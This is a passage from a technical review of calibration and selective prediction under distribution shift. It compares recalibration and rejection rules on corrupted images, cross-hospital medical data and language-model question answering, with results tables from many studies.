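The direction of the shift may explain the difference. The model was right on 18% of the RxRx1 validation images and 27% of the test images, so the test set was easier. A temperature fitted on the harder validation images probably left many test confidences too low, in which case rejecting accurate predictions improves calibration. The loss may also have favored rejecting accurate predictions, because with 1,139 classes a great many predictions are reliably wrong. Corruption instead makes photographs harder to classify, and rejection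 can reduce the resulting overconfidence while raising accuracy.

The RxRx1 result would be of little use to a laboratory that wants to know which treatment its cells received. It would be better to refit the temperature on some labelled images from the new batch, which would keep every prediction and leave accuracy at 27.4%.

### Corrections that adapt to the new domain

A correction fitted only on familiar data often leaves a large calibration error. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers of broad categories on subtypes missing from the training data, such as a new breed for a dog classifier. Temperature scaling lowered the calibration error on the new subtypes by 18% to 57%. In one collection it fell from 21.7 to 17.8 percentage points, while the error on familiar subtypes was only 1.4. *Beyond Overconfidence* found that recalibration under severe shift can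 leave a network worse calibrated than before. However, in *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* (2026), which estimated blood pressure from light sensors on the skin, recalibration generally helped most on the more difficult new datasets.

Unlabelled data from the new domain can improve the correction. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, start from a condition for calibration to survive covariate shift: at each confidence level, the average true probability must be the same in both domains. They train an extra output to estimate the true probabilities, compare its averages at each level between the domains, and train the classifier to reduce the differences. One test involved reading house numbers from street photographs after training on other collections of digits. For the small network LeNet-5, the calibration errors were:

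| Treatment | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Temperature scaling on the old domain | 61.3% |
| Dong and colleagues' method, with unlabelled street photographs | 21.5% |
| Calibration with labelled street photographs | 1.0% |

Using unlabelled photographs removed about two thirds of the error, and using labelled ones removed nearly all of it. But the method changes the classifier's weights, so it does not suit a hospital with a fixed model. It also assumes that the relation between input and label stays the same.

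*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) keeps the model fixed. Its method estimates accuracy in the new domain without labels, from how many predictions have high confidence and how often the answer changes when the input is slightly altered. It then sets the temperature so that mean confidence equals the estimated accuracy. If mean confidence is 90% and estimated accuracy is 75%, the method raises the temperature until mean confidence is 75%. Matching the overall mean does not correct the confidence of groups that need different temperatures.

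Some newer recalibrators therefore give each input its own temperature. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) bases it on how unusual the input's features are, for 3D object detection. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) uses the difference between the raw scores of the leading classes, and did consistently better than a single temperature on corrupted photographs and sketches. Both methods adjust the confidence using the kinds of signal a selector uses to decide whether to show it. The gains are not dependable. Roschewitz and colleagues tested an earlier method based on distance from familiar examples, and it helped greatly on mammograms, had little effect on many tasks, and did harm on some tissue images.

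### When does each remedy fit?

Correcting the confidence is better than rejecting inputs when the errors have a common direction. For example, if a model overstates every risk by the same amount, no selector can fix that by rejecting inputs. Correction is also better when a hospital can collect outcomes for some of its own patients, because it can then measure the direction of the errors. Correction is the only option when every input needs an answer.

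Without such outcomes, a correction depends on an assumption about the shift. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) shows that each way of adjusting predictions to a new overall rate implies a particular kind of shift. Suppose a model gives nearly all patients a 10% risk, but 20% of them turn out to have the disease. Either doubling every risk or multiplying the odds by 2.25 would correct the average. But a patient with a stated risk of 30% would get 60% under the first rule and 49% under the second, and knowing the overall rate isn't enough to determine which is right.

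Rejection makes sense when we can tell from the input that the confidence is unreliable but not whether it is too high or too low. It also makes sense when a correct answer would be too vague to use. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) makes this point about predicted ranges, which can become so wide under shift that an engineer learns nothing from them. Similarly, a calibrated 50% confidence on a scan doesn't help a doctor who would have to examine the scan from scratch anyway.

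When resources allow both, the evidence favours recalibrating first, then adding a selector to catch the errors that remain. Both models are fitted on labelled examples, perturbed or not, and the threshold is still set using unlabelled tuning data.

A hospital may also have only a black-box model, which returns probabilities but reveals nothing of its inner layers. Recalibration still works, because temperature scaling needs only the probabilities:

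$$p_k'=\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

With T = 2, a two-class prediction of 88% becomes 73%, just as it would if the engineer divided the raw scores by 2. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) fitted dozens of recalibrators in nearly 2,000 experiments using probabilities alone. On the image tasks where they also had raw scores, using the probabilities was never significantly worse. The hospital can also use Tomani and colleagues' procedure if it can run the model on noisy copies of its scans.

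A selector loses more, because an engineer would have to compute its density estimate and outlier scores with another network. If the model returns a single risk and no other network is available, the selector can only accept or reject all inputs with the same confidence together, and reporting the observed rate at each confidence level is simpler.

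## Do rejection rules hold up under real shifts?

The trained selector made its clearest gains on photographs that a program had blurred or otherwise corrupted, but hospitals face natural shifts, such as different patients, scanners or staining methods. Success on artificial shifts is weak evidence of success on natural ones. One rule nearly restored calibration on several synthetic image collections but did little on real ones. Most other tests on natural shifts have measured accuracy rather than calibration.

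### Prediction intervals on synthetic and real images

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested the same rules on both kinds of image. Their networks estimate a number, such as how many cells a microscope picture shows, and give an interval that should contain the true number 90% of the time. The share of images for which it does is the interval coverage. (Coverage on its own still means the share of inputs that a rule accepts.)

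Their most successful rule works in four steps:

1. A network outputs an estimate μ and a spread σ for each image, which give the interval μ ± 1.645σ. With an estimate of 100 cells and a spread of 4, the interval runs from 93.4 to 106.6.
2. The team widens or narrows all the intervals by the same amount until exactly 90% of them contain the true value on validation images, which come from the same source as the training images.
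3. They fit a mixture of four Gaussian distributions to the network's internal features for the training images, which are 512 numbers per image. A new image gets a low score if its features lie where this mixture has a low density.
4. They set the threshold so that 95% of the validation images pass, then keep it for the test images.

Fisch and colleagues chose in advance what share of images to accept. The threshold uses no data from the new domain, so the share accepted there can fall.

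On two synthetic collections without a shift, interval coverage was between 90% and 91% with or without rejection. The table shows the results for the shifted collections. The last column is calculated from the other three and is approximate.

| Task and shift | Interval coverage, all images | Share accepted | Interval coverage, accepted | Interval coverage, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic** | | | | |
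| Cell count, beyond the training range | 54% | 54% | 89% | 14% |
| Cell count, in a gap in the training range | 66% | 49% | 89% | 44% |
| Chair angle, beyond the training range | 62% | 66% | 90% | 9% |
| Chair angle, in a gap in the training range | 69% | 65% | 91% | 29% |
| **Real** | | | | |
| Regional wealth, new African countries | 84% | 94% | 85% | 76% |
| Heart volume, another phase of the heartbeat | 73% | 71% | 75% | 68% |
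| Brain tumour size, new scans | 87% | 97% | 88% | 51% |
| Skin lesion size, Austria to Australia | 80% | 85% | 82% | 66% |
| Area of cell nuclei, new institution | 59% | 91% | 60% | 52% |
| Building area, US cities to rural Austria | 70% | 65% | 77% | 57% |

The rule brought interval coverage close to 90% on the synthetic collections by rejecting between a third and a half of the images, but coverage never reached 90% on the real ones. The rule failed most clearly on the heart images, where it rejected 29% even though the rejected intervals were nearly as good as the accepted ones.

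Gustafsson and colleagues split a single collection of brain scans at random, so those scans hardly count as a shift. In the other five real collections, interval coverage among accepted images ranged from 60% to 85%. They repeated most of the tests with 80% and 95% intervals and found similar patterns.

### Why were the synthetic images easier?

Gustafsson and colleagues leave this question open. They suggest that real images may need a better model of which features are common. They tried two and eight Gaussian distributions instead of four, and several settings of a rule based on distance to the nearest training examples, but none of these changes helped consistently.

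The composition of the test sets suggests another explanation, which the team did not test. In the first synthetic collection, the training images show 51 to 150 cells and the test images show 1 to 200, so about half the test images fall within the training range if the counts are evenly spread. The chair networks trained on 60 of the 90 degrees covered by the test, so about two thirds of those test images fall within the training range. The rule accepted 54% and 49% of the cell images and 66% and 65% of the chair images, close to the share within the training range in each case.

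The rule could therefore succeed by finding the unshifted images, on which the network was already calibrated. The heart test has no unshifted images, because its training images show the heart at the end of a contraction and every test image shows it just before one. The rule had to find the intervals that were still reliable even though every image had shifted, which is much harder. A new hospital resembles the heart test if its scanner alters every scan, and it resembles the synthetic tests if most of its patients are like those in the training data and a few are very unusual.

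The synthetic collections change the range of the quantity the network estimates and use no blur, noise or other corruption, so this comparison does not directly test whether results on CIFAR-10-C carry over to hospitals. The rules are also simpler than the trained selector of Fisch and colleagues, which might have done better on the heart images but would have used much the same information about unusual features.

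Averaging five networks often helped more than rejection. Without rejecting any images, it raised interval coverage from 73% to 80% on the heart images and from 70% to 81% on the aerial ones. But on the tissue images from a new institution, it lowered coverage from 59% to 55%.

### Ambiguous inputs and novel inputs

Gustafsson and colleagues also tried rejecting images for which the network predicted a large spread σ. On the cell-image dataset with a gap in the range of training counts, this rule accepted 97% of the test images, but only 65% of the accepted intervals contained the true count. The network produced narrow intervals for counts it had never seen, so σ did not show which intervals were unreliable.

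Confidence thresholds have the same weakness in classification: they can catch ambiguous inputs, which lie near the boundary between two classes, but may miss novel ones far from every boundary. Take a two-class model whose log-odds equal the distance from the boundary:

| Distance from the boundary | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.9997 |

If a classifier's confidence rises with distance from its decision boundary and all its training examples lie within a distance of 4, an input at 8 gets higher confidence than any of them, even though it is unlike them. Raising the confidence threshold would therefore reject inputs that resemble the training data before rejecting this one.

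In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) compared 18 rejection methods on 44 image and tabular datasets. For 20 image datasets, they also tested 16 of the methods on images of random pixels. A good method should reject all of these images, but none did so on every dataset. On one dataset of tissue images, most methods accepted nearly all the random images.

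The best method on noise used an ensemble of ten networks and rejected inputs when the entropy of the networks' outputs was high. On average, it still accepted 46% of the noise pictures at a target coverage of 99%, and 15% at a target of 70%. The second-best method, which rejected inputs when the ensemble's average confidence was low, accepted 70% and 22%, respectively.

The geometry above probably explains much of this, because Pugnana and colleagues describe selective classification as rejecting inputs near the decision boundary. But their test did not measure how far the noise lay from the boundaries. Random pixels also differ greatly from the images a new hospital would produce, so a rule's performance on them does not show whether it will work with a new scanner or detect a subtle change in staining.

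The benchmark does show that results on familiar data poorly predict results on novel inputs. On ordinary test data, rejecting by the ensemble's average confidence ranked first for accuracy, but at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it at each coverage. A method that trains a second model to predict the classifier's loss was among the least accurate. With more than two classes, lowering its coverage from 99% to 70% did not reduce its error relative to always guessing the most common class. Yet it was one of only two methods that rejected all the noise on the tissue images.

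Pugnana and colleagues found that most methods rejected the rarer class more often in seven two-class datasets where that class made up at most a quarter of the examples. At a target coverage of 70%, 11 of the 18 methods reduced the rarer class's share among accepted inputs to less than half its overall share. This is another weakness that could matter when class frequencies change.

Suppose a rule accepts 70% of inputs, and the rarer class makes up 20% of all inputs but 10% of those accepted. The rule then accepts 35% of the rarer class and 79% of the other. If the rarer class grows to 40% of inputs in a new hospital and the inputs within each class look the same as before, coverage falls to 61%. The rule would disproportionately reject patients from the rarer class, which in medicine is often the one with the disease.

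### How far is the ordering from ideal?

Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a rule falls short of the ideal one, which accepts every correct prediction first. If a is the accuracy without rejection and c is the coverage, the ideal rule has an accuracy of

$$\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\le a,\\ a/c & \text{if } c>a.\end{cases}$$

The gap is this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy on the accepted inputs. In the ten-input example from the start, it is 12.5 percentage points at 80% coverage.

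The paper bounds the gap by a sum of five terms:

- noise in the outcomes, which limits even the best possible classifier
- a model too simple to match the best classifier
- a score that puts inputs in the wrong order
- chance variation in a finite sample
- practical problems, mainly incomplete training and distribution shift

For example, suppose a model is right on 95% of one half of its inputs and 55% of the other half, and that nothing in the inputs could separate them further. Its accuracy is 75%, so the ideal accuracy at 50% coverage is 100%. The best achievable accuracy is 95%, from accepting only the first half. If the score is imperfect and a fifth of the accepted inputs come from the second half, accuracy is

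$$0.8\times 95\%+0.2\times 55\%=87\%.$$

The gap is 13 points, of which 5 come from unpredictable outcomes and 8 from the order. A better selector could remove only the 8. (The paper's formal terms can overlap, so their sum may exceed the actual gap.)

Recalibration that preserves the order of the confidences cannot reduce the gap, because the rule still accepts the same inputs at each coverage. Temperature scaling can swap the order of two inputs when there are more than two classes. Rabanser and Papernot give a three-class example where two inputs have confidences of 0.58 and 0.51 at a temperature of 1, but 0.41 and 0.43 at a temperature of 3. Such swaps are rare and seldom improve the order much.

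The pair then measured the gap under shift. On CIFAR-10-C, they pooled all 15 corruptions at each strength, and the gap grew as the corruptions became stronger. It also grew on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting cancer, when the test images came from a different hospital system. Abstaining became less effective at separating correct predictions from wrong ones under both the artificial and the natural shift.

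These results measure accuracy, not calibration. A model can do well on one and poorly on the other, as with the earlier model that gave every patient a 20% risk, which was perfectly calibrated but could not rank them. The Camelyon17 result therefore does not show whether outcomes given a 70% probability would still occur 70% of the time among accepted patients.

Rabanser and Papernot also describe a check that is more relevant to selectors. They train a small second network to predict the classifier's mistakes from the classifier's internal features, then compare the network's squared error with that of predictions based on the classifier's confidence. The second network can do better only if the confidence is wrong within some group of inputs that the features identify. A selector for calibration needs this information.

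In tests without shift, the second network learned little beyond what the confidence score already showed on CIFAR-10, but much more on CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs. How much a selector can add to the confidence score may therefore depend on the task. A hospital with some labelled scans could check this before investing in a selector.

### Comparing correct and incorrect neighbours

Distance from the training data is a crude reason to reject an input, because a model can be right about unusual inputs. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, instead compare how typical an input is of the classifier's correct predictions and of its mistakes. Write p_c(x) for the density of inputs like x among correct predictions, and p_w(x) for the density among wrong ones. If a is the overall accuracy, Bayes' rule gives

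$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid x)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid x)}=\frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}.$$

With an accuracy of 80%, the first factor is 4. An input that is four times as typical of mistakes as of correct predictions has a ratio of one quarter, so its chance of being right is 50%. Ranking inputs by the ratio gives the same order as ranking them by their true chance of being right. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong predictions for any given share of correct predictions rejected.

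The true densities are unknown. One of the proposed scores estimates the ratio by comparing the distance u to the nearest training examples that the classifier got right with the distance v to those it got wrong:

$$s=\log v-\log u.$$

In practice, Heng and Soh average the logarithms over 25 to 50 neighbours. Suppose one input is at a distance of 4 from the correct examples and 8 from the wrong ones, while another is at a distance of 1 from both. An ordinary distance rule would reject the first input before the second, because the first is further from all the training data. A rule based on the new score would reject the second input before the first, because the score is 0.69 for the first and 0 for the second.

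They add this score, s, to λ times the logit margin, which is the difference between the classifier's two highest raw scores. They choose λ so that neither part dominates.

The table shows areas under the risk-coverage curve for a version of CLIP, rescaled so that 0 means an ideal ordering and 1 means no better than random rejection.

| Test images | Confidence | Ordinary distance | Logit margin | Correct vs wrong neighbours | Neighbours and margin |
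|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.542 | 0.643 | 0.246 | 0.230 | 0.187 |
| Artificial corruptions (ImageNet-C) | 0.328 | 0.389 | 0.226 | 0.207 | 0.175 |
| New photographs (ImageNetV2) | 0.521 | 0.618 | 0.250 | 0.231 | 0.190 |
| Sketches | 0.524 | 0.619 | 0.234 | 0.272 | 0.196 |
| Art and other renditions | 0.344 | 0.439 | 0.122 | 0.237 | 0.115 |
| Hard photographs (ImageNet-A) | 0.179 | 0.219 | 0.108 | 0.149 | 0.093 |
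| Unusual angles and backgrounds (ObjectNet) | 0.268 | 0.390 | 0.214 | 0.252 | 0.186 |

The combined score was best in every row. Without rescaling, its error rate on the test with corruptions, averaged over all coverages, was 11.3%, compared with 12.6% for the logit margin and 15.1% for confidence.

The comparison of neighbours did better than the logit margin on corruptions and on ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs collected in much the same way as the originals. The logit margin was better on the other four natural shifts, and much better on art and other renditions, so choosing between the two scores by their results on corruptions would have led to the worse choice on those four shifts. Combining the scores improved the rescaled result over the logit margin alone by 23% on corruptions but by only 6% on renditions.

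This pattern did not recur with EVA, an image classifier trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. A related neighbour score did as well as the logit margin on corruptions, worse on ImageNetV2 and slightly better on sketches. Combining the two scores again worked best on all three. So combining different kinds of evidence seems more dependable than using any single score.

All the shifted test sets also contained ordinary ImageNet photographs. A rule can score better by accepting those first, much as the density rule did with familiar cell images. The results may therefore be too optimistic for a hospital where every scan comes from a new machine. Outside images, the gains were small. For product reviews under shift, the best combination lowered the average error rate from 13.9% with confidence alone to 13.6%.

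Heng and Soh measure accuracy throughout. A selector for calibration could use the same distances, but it would have to learn where the stated confidence is wrong rather than where the answer is likely to be wrong.

### Tests across hospitals

Few studies combine a rejection rule, a natural shift and a measure of calibration among the accepted inputs. Fisch and colleagues did so with lung scans, Zollo and colleagues with a new batch of cell images, and Gustafsson and colleagues with prediction intervals. Only the Fisch and Gustafsson studies include a change of medical site. The Camelyon17 test also involves a change of hospital, but it measures accuracy rather than calibration.

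For the skin test, Gustafsson and colleagues trained the networks to estimate lesion size on 6,592 Austrian images and tested them on 2,259 Australian ones. In the tissue test, the new images came from an institution that preserved and stained tissue differently. The table compares three rejection rules, each with a threshold that accepts 95% of the validation images. The target interval coverage is 90%.

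| Rule | Skin: accepted | Skin: interval coverage | Tissue: accepted | Tissue: interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 80% | 100% | 59% |
| Feature density | 85% | 82% | 91% | 60% |
| Distance to training examples | 93% | 81% | 85% | 61% |
| Network's own spread | 78% | 80% | 99.9% | 59% |

None of the rules raised interval coverage by more than about 2.5 percentage points. The last rule accepted almost every tissue image, although two in five of its intervals missed the true value. On the same images, a simpler network that gave every image an interval of the same width reached 84% coverage without rejecting anything. The choice of base model mattered far more for these images than the choice of rejection rule.

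These tests measure interval width, so a hospital cannot use them to estimate the error in its predicted probabilities of disease. The lung test remains the closest evidence on that error. Its results favoured rejection more than those of the skin and tissue tests, but it covers 1,337 scans from one hospital, some with incomplete follow-up. It also used a trained selector, while the skin and tissue tests used single scores, so the different results could come from the selector, the task or the size of the shift.

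A hospital could separate these explanations by running several rules on the same patients with the same base model. Once outcomes are known, it could compare the calibration error of the accepted patients with that of random samples of all patients. Each sample would need to be as large as the accepted group, so that chance inflates both errors by a similar amount. The hospital would also need to record the share of patients accepted at the threshold it used. In the tissue test, the density rule's accepted share fell only from 95% to 91%, even though interval coverage had fallen from 90% to 60%.

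## Does the approach carry over to language models?

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) applied a related idea to text two years before Fisch and colleagues published theirs. It studied a system that answers questions about a passage by picking out a few of its words. The base model was BERT-base, which is small by today's standards, trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Half the test questions came from SQuAD and half from another collection, such as news or trivia questions, which stood for an unknown domain.

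A second model then used the five highest probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer to predict whether each answer was right. It was trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from a third collection, different from both SQuAD and the unknown domain. The table gives averages over all 20 ways to choose the unknown domain and the third collection from the five outside collections.

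| Rule | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Confidence threshold, base model also trained on the third collection | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD and the third collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Ideal ordering | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The third collection provides examples of how the base model fails on unfamiliar inputs without using the test domain, as simulated perturbations do for images. But someone has to label its questions, whereas a rotated photograph keeps its old label. One collection also covers only some kinds of failure. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use snippets from web pages, each helped a lot when the other was the test domain. No collection helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

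Confidence alone did badly because BERT was underconfident on SQuAD and overconfident elsewhere. At a confidence of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere. In an equal mix of the two, it would be right 62.5% of the time, so its confidence would look almost calibrated. The second model could partly separate the two groups by passage length. When all the test questions came from one collection, it had almost no advantage over a confidence threshold.

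Kamath and colleagues aimed for accurate answers rather than calibrated probabilities. They also computed coverage from the labeled test results, so they did not test a way to set the threshold in advance.

### What counts as confidence?

BERT chose among a fixed set of passages and gave each a probability. Newer language models write their answers freely, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the same answer can have many wordings. Rabanser and Papernot point out that researchers have not agreed on how to turn the probabilities of a whole text into a score for abstention.

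One option is to use token probabilities as the confidence estimate. For a multiple-choice question, the estimate is the probability of the chosen letter. For longer answers, researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.71. Researchers can also ask the model whether its answer is correct and use the probability of the word "True".

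A simpler option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *I-CALM* (2026) uses stated confidence partly because it is easy to get from a model whose internals are hidden. Another option is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) first groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.

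These measures can differ a lot. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, April 2026) compared them on nine reasoning models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron families, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The figures are averages over 36 combinations of a model with a set of maths or general questions.

| Confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
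|---|---|---|
| Token probability, whole response | 0.197 | 0.222 |
| Token probability, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.297 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 |
| Agreement with 100 other responses | 0.090 | 0.125 |
| Predicted agreement (BASC) | 0.083 | 0.162 |

BASC, the team's own method, needs only one response to each new question, instead of 100. It first collects two responses to each of a few hundred unlabelled questions and records whether they agree. It uses half of these questions to train a simple model to predict agreement from the language model's last hidden layer, and the other half to recalibrate the simple model's score. If the score is about 0.7 for 100 questions and the two responses agree on 62 of them, recalibration lowers the score to 0.62.

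The team also rejected between 5% and 90% of the answers, starting with those of lowest confidence, and compared mean confidence with accuracy separately for accepted and rejected answers. In both groups, BASC's mean confidence was much closer to accuracy than token probabilities or stated confidence were. Few studies measure the confidences that a language model's user would see after rejection. But comparing two averages is a weaker check than measuring selective calibration, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. The questions also came from the same source as those used to fit BASC.

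On new languages and new question collections, Zollo and colleagues report calibration only for all answers combined. The average calibration error was 0.110 for BASC, 0.175 for token probabilities and 0.236 for stated confidence. Agreement over 100 responses still had the lowest error, at 0.074.

Hedna, Strich and colleagues instead retrain the language model during use, whenever the incoming questions change (*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, April 2026). They use the probability of "True" as the training target, so they need no labels. They reported that this cut calibration error by 56% to 78% across four small models.

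### Which changes keep the right answer?

A paraphrase of a question should have the same answer, but a careless one can change the meaning. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore checks each paraphrase against the original label. It then trains the language model to be less certain where small changes alter its output. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) averages an unmodified model's answers over several paraphrases. Neither method trains a separate selector.

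Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question is safer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (September 2026), Maheshwari and Raina did this with TinyMU, a 229-million-parameter model that answers questions about music. They presented each of 1,187 questions with the options in four orders and averaged each option's probability across the orders. Accuracy rose from 55.7% to 59.2%, and the area under the risk-coverage curve fell from 0.293 to 0.261.

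Most of that fall seems to come from more accurate answers rather than better rejection. Random rejection gives an area equal to the error rate, which fell from 0.443 to 0.408. If we rescale the areas so that 0 is an ideal ordering and 1 is a random one, they fall only from about 0.54 to 0.53.

Abstaining based on disagreement between the four orders also worked poorly, giving an area of 0.306, which was worse than using the entropy from a single order. The model's probabilities often shifted when the order changed, but the option with the highest average probability was still correct.

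Renaming the options from A–D to 1–4, W–Z or i–iv also leaves the right answer the same, but it did much more damage. TinyMU was still biased towards the letters A to D, and averaging over the naming schemes lowered its accuracy to 42.7%. A selector trained on renamed options might mostly learn about this bias, which would be useless if users never rename the options.

Checking whether an answer changes when the options are reordered cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes in every order. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (September 2026) grouped reasoning models' answers by whether they changed with the order of the options. When the answers changed, accuracy was about 44%, but the original model still stated a confidence of 0.85. Two versions trained to state better confidence estimates gave 0.51 and 0.62. When the models gave the same wrong answer in every order, all the confidence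 measures stayed between 0.65 and 0.89, although accuracy was at most 7%.

### Taking evidence away

An engineer can also remove part of the material a question is about. The recorded answer still applies, so the engineer can still measure accuracy, but the model may no longer have enough information to find the answer.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, January 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model received up to 18 frames from each video, then only six. Ortiz also tested it with six frames taken only from the first or second half. The model's stated confidence and its token probabilities came from separate prompts, which is why accuracy differs between the two methods.

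| Confidence | Frames | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 18 | 83.2% | 76.4% | 6.8 points |
| Stated | 6 | 80.4% | 72.6% | 7.8 points |
| Token probability | 18 | 87.1% | 82.4% | 4.7 points |
| Token probability | 6 | 87.6% | 81.3% | 6.3 points |
| Token probability | 6, first half | 86.1% | 77.3% | 8.8 points |
| Token probability | 6, second half | 87.2% | 78.7% | 8.5 points |

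Ortiz concludes that the model cannot detect when it lacks evidence, because its confidence barely moved when two thirds of the frames were removed. But calibration requires confidence to follow accuracy, not the number of frames. Accuracy barely fell either, probably because many of the questions need only a few frames, so stated confidence exceeded accuracy by only slightly more than before. The halved videos are stronger evidence for Ortiz's view, because accuracy fell by four to five points while token probabilities hardly changed, nearly doubling the gap between them.

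An old threshold kept the error rate steady when Gemini saw fewer frames. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.71, the error rate was 9.4% with 18 frames and 9.3% with six, while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. The effect may differ between kinds of question. On questions about what a scene shows, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 92.6% to 86.4% while coverage stayed at 81%, but that drop in accuracy amounts to only about five answers.

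In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (May 2026), van Buuren asked gpt-4o-mini SQuAD questions ten times each, with all, some or none of the passage. On 148 questions that the model could answer reliably only with the passage, accuracy fell to 5% without it. Accuracy was low partly because these questions were chosen for needing the passage, but the most common answer still made up 52% of the responses on average. Agreement among the responses therefore greatly overstated the probability that the answer was correct.

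The entropy of the ten responses followed accuracy more closely, because it also depends on how the other responses are spread. But it fails too when the model repeats one mistake. For example, gpt-4o-mini kept answering "Asian Football Confederation" when asked what "AFC" stands for without the passage about American football. Van Buuren found such consistent errors on 41 of 400 questions.

False evidence can be worse than missing evidence. In *When Evidence Conflicts* (May 2026), language models answered biomedical questions using retrieved documents. Mean calibration error was 0.057 with a correct document and 0.456 with an incorrect one. With both documents, it was 0.084 or 0.168, depending only on their order. Swapping the documents doesn't change the right answer, so it would be a realistic perturbation for training a selector.

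Some alterations change the right response. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) replaces the correct option in clinical questions with one stating that the information is insufficient. The model should now choose that option, so a selector trained with the old label would learn the wrong target.

### Moving a selector to new questions

The most direct recent test of a change of domain is *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* by Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (October 2026). They kept Qwen3-14B fixed as the base model and trained a selector on its answers to 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The selector is an adapted copy of Qwen3-14B that judges whether an answer to a question is right. They recalibrated its probabilities on 500 more TriviaQA questions, then used everything unchanged on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google.

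The system answers only if the selector's probability is above a threshold of 0.65 or 0.85. If the probabilities are calibrated among the accepted answers, more than 65% or 85% of those answers, respectively, must be right. The baseline is a simple filter that uses Qwen's own probability of "True", recalibrated on the same 500 questions.

| Questions | Threshold | Filter: coverage | Filter: right | Selector: coverage | Selector: right |
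|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 40.2% | 77% | 41% | 84% |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.1% | 100% | 20.9% | 89% |
| NQ-Open | 0.65 | 21.2% | 37% | 14.7% | 54% |
| NQ-Open | 0.85 | 0.2% | 0% | 4.3% | 66% |

The selector met both requirements on TriviaQA but missed them by at least 11 and 19 percentage points on NQ-Open. Its ranking of answers degraded less, with a randomly chosen right answer scoring higher than a wrong one 85% of the time on TriviaQA and 79% of the time on NQ-Open. A threshold set by coverage on unlabelled questions could still use this ranking, but it would not correct the probabilities.

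The NQ-Open figures are uncertain because the selector accepted only about 21 of the 500 questions at the higher threshold. The automatic grading also marked many correct answers wrong because their wording was not on the list of accepted answers. When a person checked 150 responses with ChatGPT's help, 40 that had been counted as errors were correct. With those corrections, the selector still scored slightly worse than a system that never answers, under a rule that penalizes wrong answers, but the difference was too small to be sure which is better.

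Terven and colleagues trained only on TriviaQA. They did not try adding a third collection, which had helped in 2020, or perturbing the questions. *CALIBER* (June 2026) instead trains the language model itself to give better confidence estimates, using maths problems. It reported lower calibration error than competing training methods on science questions and TriviaQA, including with a seven-billion-parameter model.

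Even a new instruction in the prompt can invalidate a threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (July 2026) set a threshold to keep the error rate below 10% with an ordinary prompt. The error rate was 7.8% when the prompt used formal academic wording, but it exceeded 10% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A new threshold, based on labelled examples with the reasoning prompt, lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the system then answered only 36% of the questions.

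### Perturbing the model's internal numbers

Engineers can also disturb the numbers inside a language model instead of its prompt. In May 2025, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, introduced a method that works as follows:

1. For each token of an answer, take the numbers in the last hidden layer, from which the model computes the token's probability.
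2. Push these numbers, in five steps of growing size, in the direction that makes the chosen token less likely most quickly.
3. Measure the effect, such as how far the push must go before another token becomes the most likely one.
4. Feed these measurements, along with the original probabilities, to a small network that estimates whether the answer is right.

Two answers may both start with a token probability of 0.9, but one fails to hold at the first step while the other holds through all five. The network can learn from labelled answers that answers that hold through all five steps are right more often. Like the neighbour score of Heng and Soh, the network needs examples of both right and wrong answers.

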